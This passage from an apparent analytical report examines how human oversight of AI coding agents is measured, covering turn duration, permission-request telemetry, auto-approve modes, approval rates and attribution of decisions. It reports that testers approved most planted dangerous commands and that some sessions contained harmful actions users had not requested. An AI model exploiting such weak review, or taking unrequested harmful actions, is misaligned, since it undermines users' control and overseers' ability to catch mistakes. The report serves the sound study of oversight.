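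Anthropic excludes this use for two reasons. Much of it is programmatic, with Claude Code built into automated tools instead of conversing with a person. Even when a person is present, Anthropic doesn't see the whole session, though it does in its own apps. Anthropic says the excluded use is a substantial share of activity and that finding a way to measure it is a priority for future work.

Leaving out runs with no human involvement raises the measured level of oversight. If interactive sessions have d oversight events on average, and a share s of all runs have none, then

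events per run across all use = (1 − s) × d

With four prompts per interactive session, the average across all runs would be 3.2 prompts per run if a fifth of them had nobody present, and 2 if half did. Anthropic hasn't published the share of runs with nobody present, so nobody outside the company can make the correction.

The formula also treats the excluded runs as having no oversight, which is partly wrong. Developers who use Claude Code inside another company's editor may read every change as it appears. A nightly run may end in a pull request that a colleague reviews the next morning. The excluded group mixes work that nobody checked with work that people checked where Anthropic couldn't see it, and an estimate for all use would have to separate the two.

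The exclusion can distort trends as well as levels. Suppose a team runs 100 interactive sessions a week, 50 on routine jobs with 1 prompt each and 50 on hard jobs with 7 prompts each. The average is 4 prompts per session. The team then moves the routine jobs to scheduled scripts. The average for interactive sessions rises to 7, which looks like closer oversight, even though people now type 350 prompts a week instead of 400 for the same 100 jobs.

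Including such runs can cause the opposite error. If the figures for Anthropic's staff covered every internal run, a rise in runs with nobody present from none to 39 percent of the total would have cut the average from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions, even if people intervened as often as before in the other runs.

Other data may mix sessions started by people and by scripts in unknown proportions. The telemetry Jellyfish Research used has no field that directly records which of the two started a session. Jellyfish could have inferred this from two other fields but did not, so some of its sessions, whose median length is one minute, may be scripted.

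## Elapsed time and agent working time

An hour has a fixed length, unlike a turn, session or task, but an hourly rate of oversight still depends on which time is counted. In the worked session, 8 oversight events happened in 48 minutes, which is 10 per hour. The agent worked for only 30 of those minutes, so the rate per hour of agent work is 16. An analyst could also report the share of time in which the developer was active. That share could be anywhere from a few percent to 100 percent, because she was active for at least some of the 18 minutes when the agent waited for her and may have watched it work for the other 30.

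### Five subagents for ten minutes

The choice between elapsed time and agent working time matters more when several agents work at once. Suppose a developer asks an agent to check five parts of a program. The agent starts five subagents, which work in parallel for ten minutes. She types one correction while they work, then reads the results for five minutes. Her opening prompt and the correction count as two oversight events.

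| What one counts | Time | Oversight events per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time, including her reading | 15 minutes | 8 |
| Time during which any subagent was running | 10 minutes | 12 |
| Agent working time, added up over the five subagents | 50 minutes | 2.4 |

Agent working time is usually given in agent-hours. If the five subagents had worked one after another, the elapsed time would have been 50 minutes, but the agent-hours would have been the same. Agent-hours are therefore a better measure than elapsed time of how much agents did.

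Subagents' working time is easy to count twice, however. In the traces that Claude Code can export, a subagent's model requests and tool calls are nested inside the main agent's call that started it. An analyst who added up the length of every record would count 50 minutes for the five calls that started subagents and up to 50 more for the work inside them.

Agent-hours can also exceed the hours in a day. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, users at the 99th percentile at the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of Codex turns per day by June 2026. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026) gives 71 hours for the 99th percentile and 2.5 hours for the median OpenAI worker. Reaching 71 hours takes about three agents running around the clock, or nine during an eight-hour working day.

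If the heavy user typed 60 messages in eight hours at work and the median worker typed 20, their rates would be 7.5 and 2.5 messages per hour. The order reverses per agent-hour, with about 0.8 messages for the heavy user and 8 for the median worker. The hourly rate at work measures how busy the person is, while the rate per agent-hour measures how much direction the agents get for each hour they work.

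### Which idle minutes to include

Elapsed time includes all the time an open session spends waiting for its user. In the TraceLab data, Zhu and colleagues found that this waiting made up 92.3 percent of session time, mostly because people left some sessions open for hours or days. When they capped each wait at one hour, the share fell to 64.3 percent. Dividing the average of 9.2 prompts per session by three measures of time gives very different rates:

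| How one measures the time | Average per session | Prompts per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 8.2 hours | 1.1 |
| Elapsed time, with each wait capped at one hour | 1.8 hours | 5.1 |
| Time when the model or its tools were running | 40 minutes | 14 |

*CacheWise* (2026), a study of how to run models for coding agents efficiently, measures a session from the first model request to the last. This leaves out anything the developer does after the final request, which may include their main review of the work. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, has two measures. One covers the whole session but drops every idle period longer than two minutes, and the other adds up the time from each prompt to the agent's response.

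A two-minute limit removes a lot of ordinary reading. In TraceLab, the median wait before a person's next message was 1.4 minutes, and one wait in ten lasted more than 20.6 minutes. If a developer read the changes for ten minutes before replying, the limit would exclude those ten minutes from the total, but it would count all of a 90-second wait. The careful reader would seem to send more messages per hour than she did.

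*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a paper on 13.5 million sessions, which had a median length of 4.2 minutes and a mean of 62.6 minutes. TraceLab's median is similar, at 5.1 minutes, but its mean is nearly eight times that of the larger dataset. Dividing average turns by average length gives 5.8 turns per hour in the larger dataset and 1.1 in TraceLab. Capping waits at one hour raises TraceLab's rate to 5.1 turns per hour, so long idle periods may explain much of the difference.

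### How long agents work in one turn

Turn duration is a common measure of how long agents work alone because it leaves out the time between turns. Anthropic found that the median Claude Code turn lasted around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

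The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause and suggested that experienced users were also coming to trust Claude Code and giving it more ambitious work.

The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that people returned from the holidays to more narrowly defined work, and that the mix of turns changed as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. New users could lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length even if nobody changed their habits. If they contributed half of all turns and almost none of the very long ones, the 99.9th percentile for everyone would be about the 99.8th percentile for the earlier users.

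Anthropic's published series stops in February 2026. Later figures come from Jellyfish Research, which reported the 99.9th-percentile turn length by model. For Claude Opus 4.6, it stayed at about 70 to 100 minutes. For the newer Opus 4.7, it peaked above 150 minutes soon after people began using the model, then settled near 90 by late April. These figures are about twice Anthropic's, but Jellyfish has different users and different rules for where a turn begins and ends, so the gap doesn't show that turns doubled in length after February.

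How common very long turns are depends heavily on who the users are. The median turn in TraceLab lasted 38 seconds, close to Anthropic's figure, but 1% of turns lasted at least 43.9 minutes. Turns of about that length were roughly ten times as common among TraceLab's developers as among Claude Code's users in January.

Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy. Turns can get shorter even when agents do the same amount of work, because more capable models can finish sooner and subagents can do several parts at once. More ambitious tasks make turns longer. Anthropic measures only the net effect of these changes, and its user population is changing too.

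A faster model can make people appear to direct their agents much more closely, even if they work the same way as before. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times faster. In TraceLab, the model's own output took up about 41 percent of the time in a turn, and tools took most of the rest. If all of that output came 2.5 times faster, the average turn would be about a quarter shorter, and prompts per hour of agent work would rise by a third.

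### Waiting inside a turn

A few slow tool calls take up roughly half the time in a turn. Zhu and colleagues found that calls longer than one minute made up 4 percent of all calls but 85 percent of tool time, and tools take about 60 percent of the time in a turn. In Claude Code, they were 4.9 percent of calls and 92 percent of tool time, and in Codex they were 3.1 percent and 61 percent. If all these slow calls had finished instantly, prompts per hour of agent work would have roughly doubled.

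Some of those slow calls were waiting for a person. Claude Code's question tool returns only when the user answers, which can take minutes, and the wait counts as tool time. For Claude Code, Zhu and colleagues measured each call from when the model made it to when the result came back, which presumably includes any wait for permission. If so, a developer who takes ten minutes to approve a command adds ten minutes to the agent's working time, which lowers her events per hour.

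Codex's logs allow a partial check, because they usually record how long the tool ran as well as the time from call to result. For the calls with both times, the tools ran for 341.5 of 418.1 hours. The other 76.6 hours include any waits for approval, as well as the time taken to start programs and pass back results. In Claude Code, an organisation can separate approval waits from running time more cleanly by switching on tracing, a test feature that is off by default. Each tool call then has one record for the wait for a permission decision and another for the run.

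Other waits depend on how a company builds software. Jellyfish Research examined a small sample of the longest runs. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests and deployment steps, and another ran a scheduled check every ten minutes and produced nothing. Jellyfish also inferred from commits and pull requests that long runs on user interfaces and data pipelines mostly waited for tests and large jobs, while work on login and access control had the least idle time.

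Suppose an agent writes code for 10 minutes after one prompt, then waits 170 minutes for the tests. The prompt rate is one in three hours, or 0.33 per hour. If faster test servers cut the wait to 20 minutes, the rate rises to 2 per hour, although the developer typed the same prompt and the agent wrote the same code.

Excluding all waiting time would fix this example but create a problem in other cases. The model is idle while a test suite runs, but it is also idle while a command it started converts a live database to a new format, and a person may badly want to stop that conversion halfway. Waiting time is safe to exclude only when the process the agent is waiting for can't do any harm.

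### Counting active time

Claude Code's telemetry counts active time in seconds, excluding idle periods. It labels this time "user" for keyboard interactions and "cli" for tool execution and the model's responses. An analyst can estimate the person's share of active time by dividing the "user" seconds by the total.

It isn't clear whether the counter includes time spent reading. Anthropic's general description includes reading responses, but its definition of the "user" label mentions only the keyboard. In the worked session, the developer might have typed for 4 of the 18 minutes in which the agent waited. If the counter includes only typing, her share of the counted time is 4 of 34 minutes, or 12 percent. If it also includes the other 14 minutes, her share is 18 of 48, or 38 percent. Anthropic also doesn't specify whether subagents working in parallel each add their own time.

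Researchers can see more on a recording of the developer's screen. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, assigned every moment of each session to exactly one activity, such as writing a prompt, monitoring the agent or reviewing its output. Two researchers independently labelled 20 percent of the recordings. The study counted approvals, rejections and similar events separately because they have no duration.

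This method captures the watching and reading that logs miss, but only where attention is visible on the screen. The researchers didn't try to infer why someone was looking at code, because the recording alone can't show that. Labelling recordings by hand also takes too much work for a company with thousands of daily sessions.

### Testing the supervision share

Jellyfish Research defines supervision as the percentage of a turn's time in which a person is actively involved. It calls supervision low at 30 percent or less, medium from 30 to 50 percent, and high above 50 percent. Supervision is low in 9 percent of the shortest 90 percent of turns and in 83 percent of the longest 0.1 percent. It is almost never high in the longest turns.

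It would be easy to conclude that people pay less attention to agents that run for longer. But if a person is active for h minutes of a turn that lasts T minutes, then

supervision share = h / T

and the share falls as T grows, even if h never changes. With two active minutes in every turn, the result is:

| Length of turn | Minutes active | Supervision share | Jellyfish's label |
|---|---|---|---|
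| 3 minutes | 2 | 67% | High |
| 5 minutes | 2 | 40% | Medium |
| 10 minutes | 2 | 20% | Low |
| 60 minutes | 2 | 3% | Low |

The same two minutes of human activity move from high to low supervision only because the turn is longer. A turn gets the low label whenever it lasts at least 3.3 times as long as the person was active. The longest turns in Jellyfish's data lasted more than an hour, so a person had to be active for more than 18 minutes to avoid the label. The 17 percent of these turns that avoided it are therefore the more surprising result.

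The share can fall even when people give more attention. A developer who is active for 2 minutes of a 5-minute turn has a share of 40 percent, while one who is active for 10 minutes of a 60-minute turn has a share of 17 percent, despite being active for five times as long. Jellyfish would need to publish the active minutes to show whether people give less attention during long runs.

Under Jellyfish's definition, a turn contains no user minutes, so every turn should have a supervision share of zero. If the published shares describe sessions, each turn may have received the share of its whole session.

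If every turn in a session were labeled by the user's share of the total session time, one long turn could change the label of all the others. Suppose a session has four agent turns of 2 minutes each, with 8 minutes of user activity between them. The user's share is 8 of 16 minutes, or 50 percent, which counts as medium supervision. If the agent then runs for an hour after 2 more minutes of user activity, the share drops to 10 of 78 minutes, or 13 percent. All five turns would then count as low supervision, although nothing about the first four had changed.

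Counting in whole minutes distorts short turns in the other direction. If a user types for five seconds and the agent answers within a minute, the data may show one minute for each, a user share of 50 percent. With one user minute, the agent must work for at least three minutes before the share falls to 30 percent or less. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, so few short turns would count as low supervision, regardless of what people did.

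Jellyfish also describes low-supervision sessions as ones where "the human barely types". A developer who spends half an hour reading every change in her editor would fall into that group. The 83 percent figure is best read as evidence that people type for a small part of long runs.

### Neglect time

Robot designers faced a similar problem before coding agents existed. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich assume that a robot becomes less effective the longer its user ignores it. They define neglect time as how long the robot stays above a minimum acceptable level of effectiveness without attention. One of their examples is a robot that travels in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops. Its neglect time is how long it can travel before it needs a new direction.

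They combine neglect time (NT) with interaction effort (IE), which is roughly the time a person needs to instruct and check the robot:

robot attention demand = IE / (IE + NT)

fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE

Attention demand is the fraction of a person's time that one robot takes up, and fan-out estimates how many robots that person can run at once. If a developer spends 5 minutes instructing and checking a coding agent, which then works usefully for 20 minutes, the agent takes up a fifth of her time, so she could manage about five such agents. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used a closely related measure, neglect tolerance, to determine how people could use the time a robot leaves free, including to manage several robots.

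Attention demand is similar to Jellyfish's supervision share, since both divide human minutes by total minutes. They differ because neglect time covers only the period in which the robot is still doing acceptable work. If an agent spends two hours repeating a repair that can't succeed, its turn lasts two hours, but its neglect time may be ten minutes. Turn duration can also be shorter than neglect time, because an agent that finishes a small job in 45 seconds might have worked well for much longer on a larger one.

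Olsen and Goodrich suggest two ways to measure neglect time:

- Researchers can give the robot random goals in random places and time how long it keeps making progress. The result doesn't depend on the user.
- They can time the gap in real use between one instruction and either a new instruction or a drop below the minimum. The result then depends on trust, since a user who distrusts the robot will step in sooner.

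Turn duration in product logs is close to the second method but doesn't test whether the work was still acceptable. Current logs don't mark the point at which a coding agent's work went wrong, so someone would have to find it, perhaps by checking when the agent's test results stopped improving. Olsen and Goodrich also warn that an agent's apparent progress can mislead, as when a robot moves quickly towards its target but into a dead end. In their experiments, users often noticed such problems before the robot detected them.

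They also show that neglect time has the same weakness as turn duration. A designer can increase it by slowing the robot down, since a slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Interaction effort is also hard to measure, because most of it is thinking, and nobody can tell from the controls whether a user is concentrating or daydreaming. It also changes as people add robots, because they have to remember what each one is doing. According to Vaughan, 28.6 percent of OpenAI's workers regularly oversee five or more agents at once. If one of these workers divides her attention equally among her agents, each gets at most a fifth of it, however many messages she sends.

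### METR's time horizon

The best-known figures for how long AI agents can work are based on how long tasks take people. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50 percent. Anthropic's autonomy study cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and explains that the figure describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model runs. The agent may finish such a task in far less time.

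The two are easy to confuse. Jellyfish Research used METR's trend to predict that agents would be able to run for as long as four hours on a single task by the end of 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview by saying that the model "could work for" at least 16 hours, which a reader could mistake for running time. By contrast, OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* reports actual running time. As an experiment, an OpenAI developer had Codex build a design tool from an empty project, and it worked for about 25 hours without interruption.

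An oversight ratio can change by a large factor depending on whether the denominator is agent working time or human-equivalent time. If an agent takes 30 minutes to finish a task that would take a person five hours, and the developer steps in twice, the rate is 4 interventions per hour of agent work but 0.4 per hour of human-equivalent work.

Human-equivalent hours are useful as a denominator because they don't change when a model gets faster, when tests are slow, or when the agent splits the work among subagents. But someone has to estimate them for every piece of everyday work, and the estimates can be wrong. OpenAI estimated that by May 2026, 80.6 percent of its users had made a request that would take a person more than half an hour. An oversight ratio based on such estimates would measure how much human input a given amount of work needed, but not how long the agents ran unattended.

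## Permission requests and decisions

Instead of measuring an agent's activity in tool calls, sessions or hours, an analyst can count the occasions that called for someone's judgement, as either permission requests or decisions. A permission request occurs when the harness must settle whether a tool call may run, either by applying a rule or by asking a person. A decision is a choice about the work itself, such as whether a date range includes its last day. Some harnesses log permission requests exactly, but decisions have no log entry of their own, so someone has to identify them in the transcript.

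### The tool-decision event

Claude Code's telemetry includes an event called tool_decision, which the harness logs each time it settles a permission request. According to Anthropic, the event gives the tool's name, the identifier of the call, the outcome (accept or reject) and the source of that outcome. It covers every tool, whereas the counter for file edits covers only three. In an interactive session, the six sources have these meanings:

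| Source | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| config | A setting, a rule, the permission mode or an earlier answer settled the request without a prompt | Accept or reject |
| hook | A program that Claude Code runs automatically at set points returned the decision | Accept or reject |
| user_permanent | The user chose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule | Accept |
| user_temporary | The user allowed the call once, or allowed file edits or reads for the rest of the session | Accept |
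| user_abort | The user dismissed the prompt without answering | Reject |
| user_reject | The user chose "No" | Reject |

The share of requests that a person decided is

share decided by a person = U / D

where U is the number of events with one of the four "user" sources and D is the number of all tool_decision events. If the worked session had run in Claude Code without hooks, its 40 tool calls would have produced 40 events, 4 from the user and 36 from config. The developer decided 10 percent of the requests.

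D has to include the requests that rules settled, because dividing only by the requests that reached the developer would make the share 100 percent in every session. But D is then almost the same as the number of tool calls, and it changes in the same way when an agent merges several commands into one call. The event does make it easy to leave out calls that need little judgement. Without the seven file reads, the developer's share rises to 4 of 33, or 12 percent.

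Two of the sources are hard to classify. A user may dismiss a prompt because she objects to the command, or because she wants to type something else first. A hook usually applies a fixed rule, but an organisation could write one that forwards the request to a colleague, and the source would still be "hook".

### One answer, many calls

Suppose an agent runs a project's tests 30 times in a week. One developer chooses "don't ask again" at the first prompt. Claude Code logs one user_permanent event and 29 config events, so by this count she decided 3 percent of the requests. Her colleague answers "Yes" 30 times, so he decided all of them. Both allowed the same command, and the colleague may have stopped reading the prompt after the second day. Through the Agent SDK, the first developer would score 100 percent for a single answer, because the later calls would also be labeled user_permanent.

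There is a case for crediting her with the other 29 runs, since she chose to allow the command. But the command may not do the same thing each time. `npm test` runs whatever test script the project defines, and the agent can edit that script, so the command she approved on Monday may run a different program by Friday.

An analyst can't easily settle this from the log, because a config event doesn't identify which setting or rule applied. It could have been the developer's saved rule, her employer's policy, the permission mode, or Claude Code's classification of the tool as safe. If detailed logging is on, the event includes the command, so an analyst could match later calls to earlier answers. This method would miss rules that people saved before logging began or wrote directly into a settings file.

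Such rules are common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. An analyst could therefore report a range. If the developer in the worked session decided 4 requests on the spot and 12 more followed from her earlier answers, her share is between 10 and 40 percent, depending on how much those earlier answers count.

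### Refused calls

Claude Code also logs a tool_result event when a tool finishes, with a field for the source of the permission decision. The tool_decision event is still needed to record refusals, because a refused call never runs and produces no result. Suppose an agent makes 40 requests. Rules allow 30, and the developer allows 6 and refuses 4. The 4 refused requests would have no tool_result events.

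| What one computes | From tool_decision events | From tool_result events |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 40 | 36 |
| Events that a person decided | 10 | 6 |
| Share decided by a person | 25% | 17% |
| Refusals | 4 | 0 |
| Refusals as a share of her answers | 40% | 0% |

An analyst who used only the results would conclude that this developer approves everything. This error is largest for the people who refuse most often. By default, the tool_decision event records only the tool's name, so finding out which command she refused also requires detailed logging.

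### Sessions on full auto-approve

Many sessions contain no human decisions about permissions because the user has turned the prompts off. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, which lets Claude run without manual approval, in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

Anthropic interprets this as users steadily gaining trust, though the default settings may also play a part. Part of the rise may also come from a selection effect, because the comparison is between different people. Nobody in the data had used the product for more than about five months, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged at least about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approve from the start.

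The share of sessions on auto-approve can also understate how much activity runs without approval. Suppose 40 of 100 sessions run on auto-approve and make 100 tool calls each, while the other 60 make 25 calls each. Then 73 percent of the calls happen in auto-approve sessions.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a similar figure with a different definition. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permissions, though users can switch modes partway through. Other sessions keep the prompts but have rules so broad that few prompts appear. Anthropic counts 5 percent who allow any shell command and another 43 percent who allow interpreters such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules.

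A third arrangement has since become common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the original default was deliberately conservative and asked for approval of every file write and shell command. In auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless someone had chosen another default.

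In telemetry, auto mode is hard to distinguish from having no check. Anthropic's definition of the config source includes decisions based on the permission mode, so it presumably covers both calls the classifier allowed and calls in bypass mode. Claude Code logs an event when the mode changes, but a session that stays in one mode never produces that event.

### Approval without scrutiny

An approval shows that a person allowed a call, but not that she checked it. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and it takes so high a rate as a sign that many people click through without reading. But it also accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful reviewer would approve too. If d is the share of prompts that ask for something dangerous, c is the chance that a person refuses a dangerous request, and r is the chance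 that she refuses a safe one, then

refusal rate = d × c + (1 − d) × r

If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who catches every danger and one who catches none will have refusal rates only 0.1 percentage points apart. The approval rate therefore can't show whether people are reading the prompts.

In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

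A log of that experiment would list 910 dangerous commands as approved by a human. Coverage per permission request would stay at 100 percent throughout a long session, even as the chance of catching a dangerous command fell by more than two-thirds.

The experiment also helps explain why people refuse 3 percent of prompts in ordinary use. If people caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands and refused nothing else, 22 percent of all prompts would have to be dangerous to produce that refusal rate. That is implausible, so people must refuse most of these prompts for other reasons, such as preferring a different approach.

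The testers weren't protecting their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people are at work. Anthropic also published the result to justify a new default in its product. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands when working on their own code, they would miss more than half.

People seem to pay more attention to larger proposals. When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time. Some may reject a plan only because that is the usual way to ask for a revision, but the rejection rate still suggests that an approved plan is better evidence of human judgement than an approved command.

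Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how people check finished code. Their 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it was wrong but passed the checks that participants had to run before handing it in. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. In 71 tasks with a silent defect and a usable result, participants got this far:

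| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, bringing the total to 28 of 71, or 39 percent. Counting a task as overseen whenever the participant made an extra check would put coverage at 92 percent. Many of those checks were generic, such as rerunning the example that came with the task or telling the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should have been zero.

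Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, so asking how sure they were wouldn't have helped much. Experience made more difference, with beginners fixing 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57 percent. The same recorded approval can therefore mean very different things depending on who gave it.

Participants who fixed the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, against 5.8 minutes for those who missed it, and typed for a smaller share of that time. Measures of supervision that count typing would therefore favour the less effective reviewers. With Claude Code's tracing switched on, an analyst could discount approvals that took under a second. A long wait is harder to interpret, because the user may have been reading the command or away from the computer.

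Scrutiny may also fade quickly when nothing goes wrong. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If the pattern holds for permission prompts, it is a serious problem, since almost every prompt follows a long run of harmless ones.

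The tasks were small, the researchers planted the defects, and participants fixed 8 to 75 percent of them depending on the task. The 39 percent therefore does not estimate how often developers catch mistakes at work. However, both experiments divide by the number of occasions when a careful person should have objected, which ordinary logs do not record. An organisation could measure this itself by planting harmless test prompts among the real ones.

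### Whether people should approve every action

Anthropic advises against requiring people to approve every action because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic would judge oversight by whether people can notice problems and step in.

The experiment with paid testers supports the first half of this argument. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0 percent. Of the 116 it missed, the testers refused 6. Also requiring a person's approval at every step would therefore have raised the total to 943, or 89.6 percent, a gain of only 0.6 percentage points.

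Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. At the level of damage to a live system, 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, against 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. But the denominator includes only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. If 10 sessions in each group caused such harm, and the systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, the percentages would be the same as those reported. The comparison is informative only if the systems flag both kinds of session in the same way.

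Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, point out that even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. An organisation that doesn't yet trust an agent can therefore use step-by-step approval to limit what it does without making it less capable. Approval also comes before the action, which matters when the action can't be undone. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

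Approval also has to be compared with the realistic alternative. A person who refuses 13.6 percent of dangerous commands is a poor safeguard, but better than none. The users on full auto-approve in the February study had turned off approvals before auto mode existed, so no classifier like auto mode's replaced their judgement. Whether they were safer depended on how well they monitored the agent. The evidence that they monitored it is the rise in interruptions per turn, which longer turns could also explain. The experiment tested people who answer prompts and did not test people who watch an agent and step in.

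The evidence favours asking people for permission rarely, about the actions that matter most. In Anthropic's API sample, 0.8 percent of tool calls seemed irreversible. Asking only about those would mean about one prompt per 125 calls, and people might read each one more carefully than they would the fiftieth routine request of the day. Approvals per tool call would then be very low, even if oversight had improved.

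### Who makes the decisions

Permission prompts tend to concern individual commands, while many of the choices that shape the result come up in conversation or never come up at all. In its June 2026 study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic tried to count these choices directly. The model that listed the decisions and attributed them to the user or to Claude also sorted them into two kinds. Planning decisions settle what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions settle which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. Each session then had two figures, the user's share of each kind, which averaged about 70 percent and 20 percent. Applied to the worked session, the method might produce this list:

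| Decision | Kind | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| Let the program accept a range of dates | Planning | Developer |
| Improve the error messages | Planning | Developer |
| Leave the unrelated part of the program alone | Planning | Developer |
| Stop when the tests pass | Planning | Agent |
| Choose how users type the dates | Execution | Agent |
| Choose the files to change | Execution | Agent |
| Word the error messages | Execution | Agent |
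| Choose which tests to run | Execution | Agent |

The developer made 75 percent of the planning decisions and none of the execution decisions. In the same session, she decided 10 percent of the permission requests. Her share of planning decisions better reflects her influence on the result, while her share of permission requests better reflects her control over the agent's access to her machine.

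The list of decisions is a matter of judgement. How users type the dates affects everyone who uses the program, so another model might classify this as a planning decision, and the developer's share of planning decisions would fall to 60 percent. Listing ten execution decisions instead of four would leave her shares of planning and execution decisions unchanged, but would cut her share of all decisions from 38 to 21 percent. An agent that explains its choices at length may also be credited with more decisions than one that makes the same choices silently.

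A decision is difficult to attribute when both the user and the agent contribute to it. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped by itself, 35 percent of the time it was to offer the user a choice between approaches. If the user replies "the first one", she made the choice, but Claude decided which options she saw. The classifier attributes each decision to either the user or Claude. It would attribute a choice to the user even if she picked at random, much as a log records an approval even if the user didn't read the command.

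The averages give every session the same weight. Suppose one session has 2 planning decisions, both by the user, and another has 40, of which the user made 10. The user's average share is 63 percent, but the user made only 29 percent of the planning decisions. The method also gives each decision the same importance, so choosing a database counts as much as choosing a heading.

Anthropic checked its classifiers against telemetry and a strong reference model. Over 90 percent of the sessions that its classifiers labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes in telemetry. This supports the labels for the type of work, but telemetry doesn't record who made a decision. Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agree with the reference model on the majority of sessions, but that could be anything over half, and both models could make the same mistake.

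The number of actions per turn gives some indirect evidence that the classifier detects who is in control. Claude took about 8 actions per turn when users made more than 80 percent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions. However, the classifier read the same transcripts that the actions come from, so a long run of actions may itself have led it to credit Claude with more decisions.

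### The share of research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. That could be a share of projects, tasks, hours or decisions. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads take two hours each and the tasks that people lead take ten. If Claude leads 26 percent of the tasks, it leads 7 percent of the hours. If it leads 26 percent of the hours, it leads 64 percent of the tasks.

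The word "leads" also needs a rule, because under the June study's averages, people would lead the typical session if judged by planning decisions, and Claude would lead it if judged by execution decisions. The 26 percent also does not measure oversight, since a person could review every result of a project that Claude leads, or none from a project that a colleague leads.

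## How the unit changes the measured level and trend

Oversight ratios depend on the unit of action, just as the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads depends on whether one counts tasks or hours. Simple arithmetic shows how much the ratio changes between units and when a trend measured in one unit holds in another.

### Converting one ratio into another

Let N(u) be the agent's activity counted in unit u, and R(u) the oversight ratio in that unit. Then R(u) = H / N(u), and for any other unit v, R(v) = H / N(v). Since H is the same in both,

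R(u) = R(v) × N(v) / N(u)

The fraction N(v) / N(u) is the average number of v in each u. The worked session had 0.20 oversight events per tool call and 40 calls in 3 turns, or 13.3 calls per turn. Multiplying 0.20 by 13.3 gives 2.7 events per turn. The session's 8 events produce all of these ratios:

| Unit | Count | Oversight events |
|---|---|---|
| Model steps | 30 | 26.7 per 100 |
| Tool calls | 40 | 20 per 100 |
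| Shell commands counted singly, plus the 15 other calls | 75 | 10.7 per 100 |
| File edits | 8 | 1 per edit |
| Commits | 2 | 4 per commit |
| Turns | 3 | 2.7 per turn |
| Tasks | 1 | 8 per task |
| Elapsed time | 48 minutes | 10 per hour |
| Agent working time | 30 minutes | 16 per hour |

All nine figures are correct, but they can give different impressions of the same 48 minutes. The developer seems to have rarely left the agent alone when oversight is measured as eight events per task, but to have let it run when it is measured as 10.7 events per 100 actions. A level is hard to interpret without another figure in the same unit to compare it with.

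The number of tool calls per turn can be used to convert a per-call ratio to a per-turn ratio only if both ratios have the same numerator. It can't convert one company's approvals per tool call into another's prompts per turn. The number of calls per turn must also come from the same activity as the ratio being converted. A figure from interactive sessions can't be used to convert a ratio that includes scheduled runs.

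### When a trend carries over

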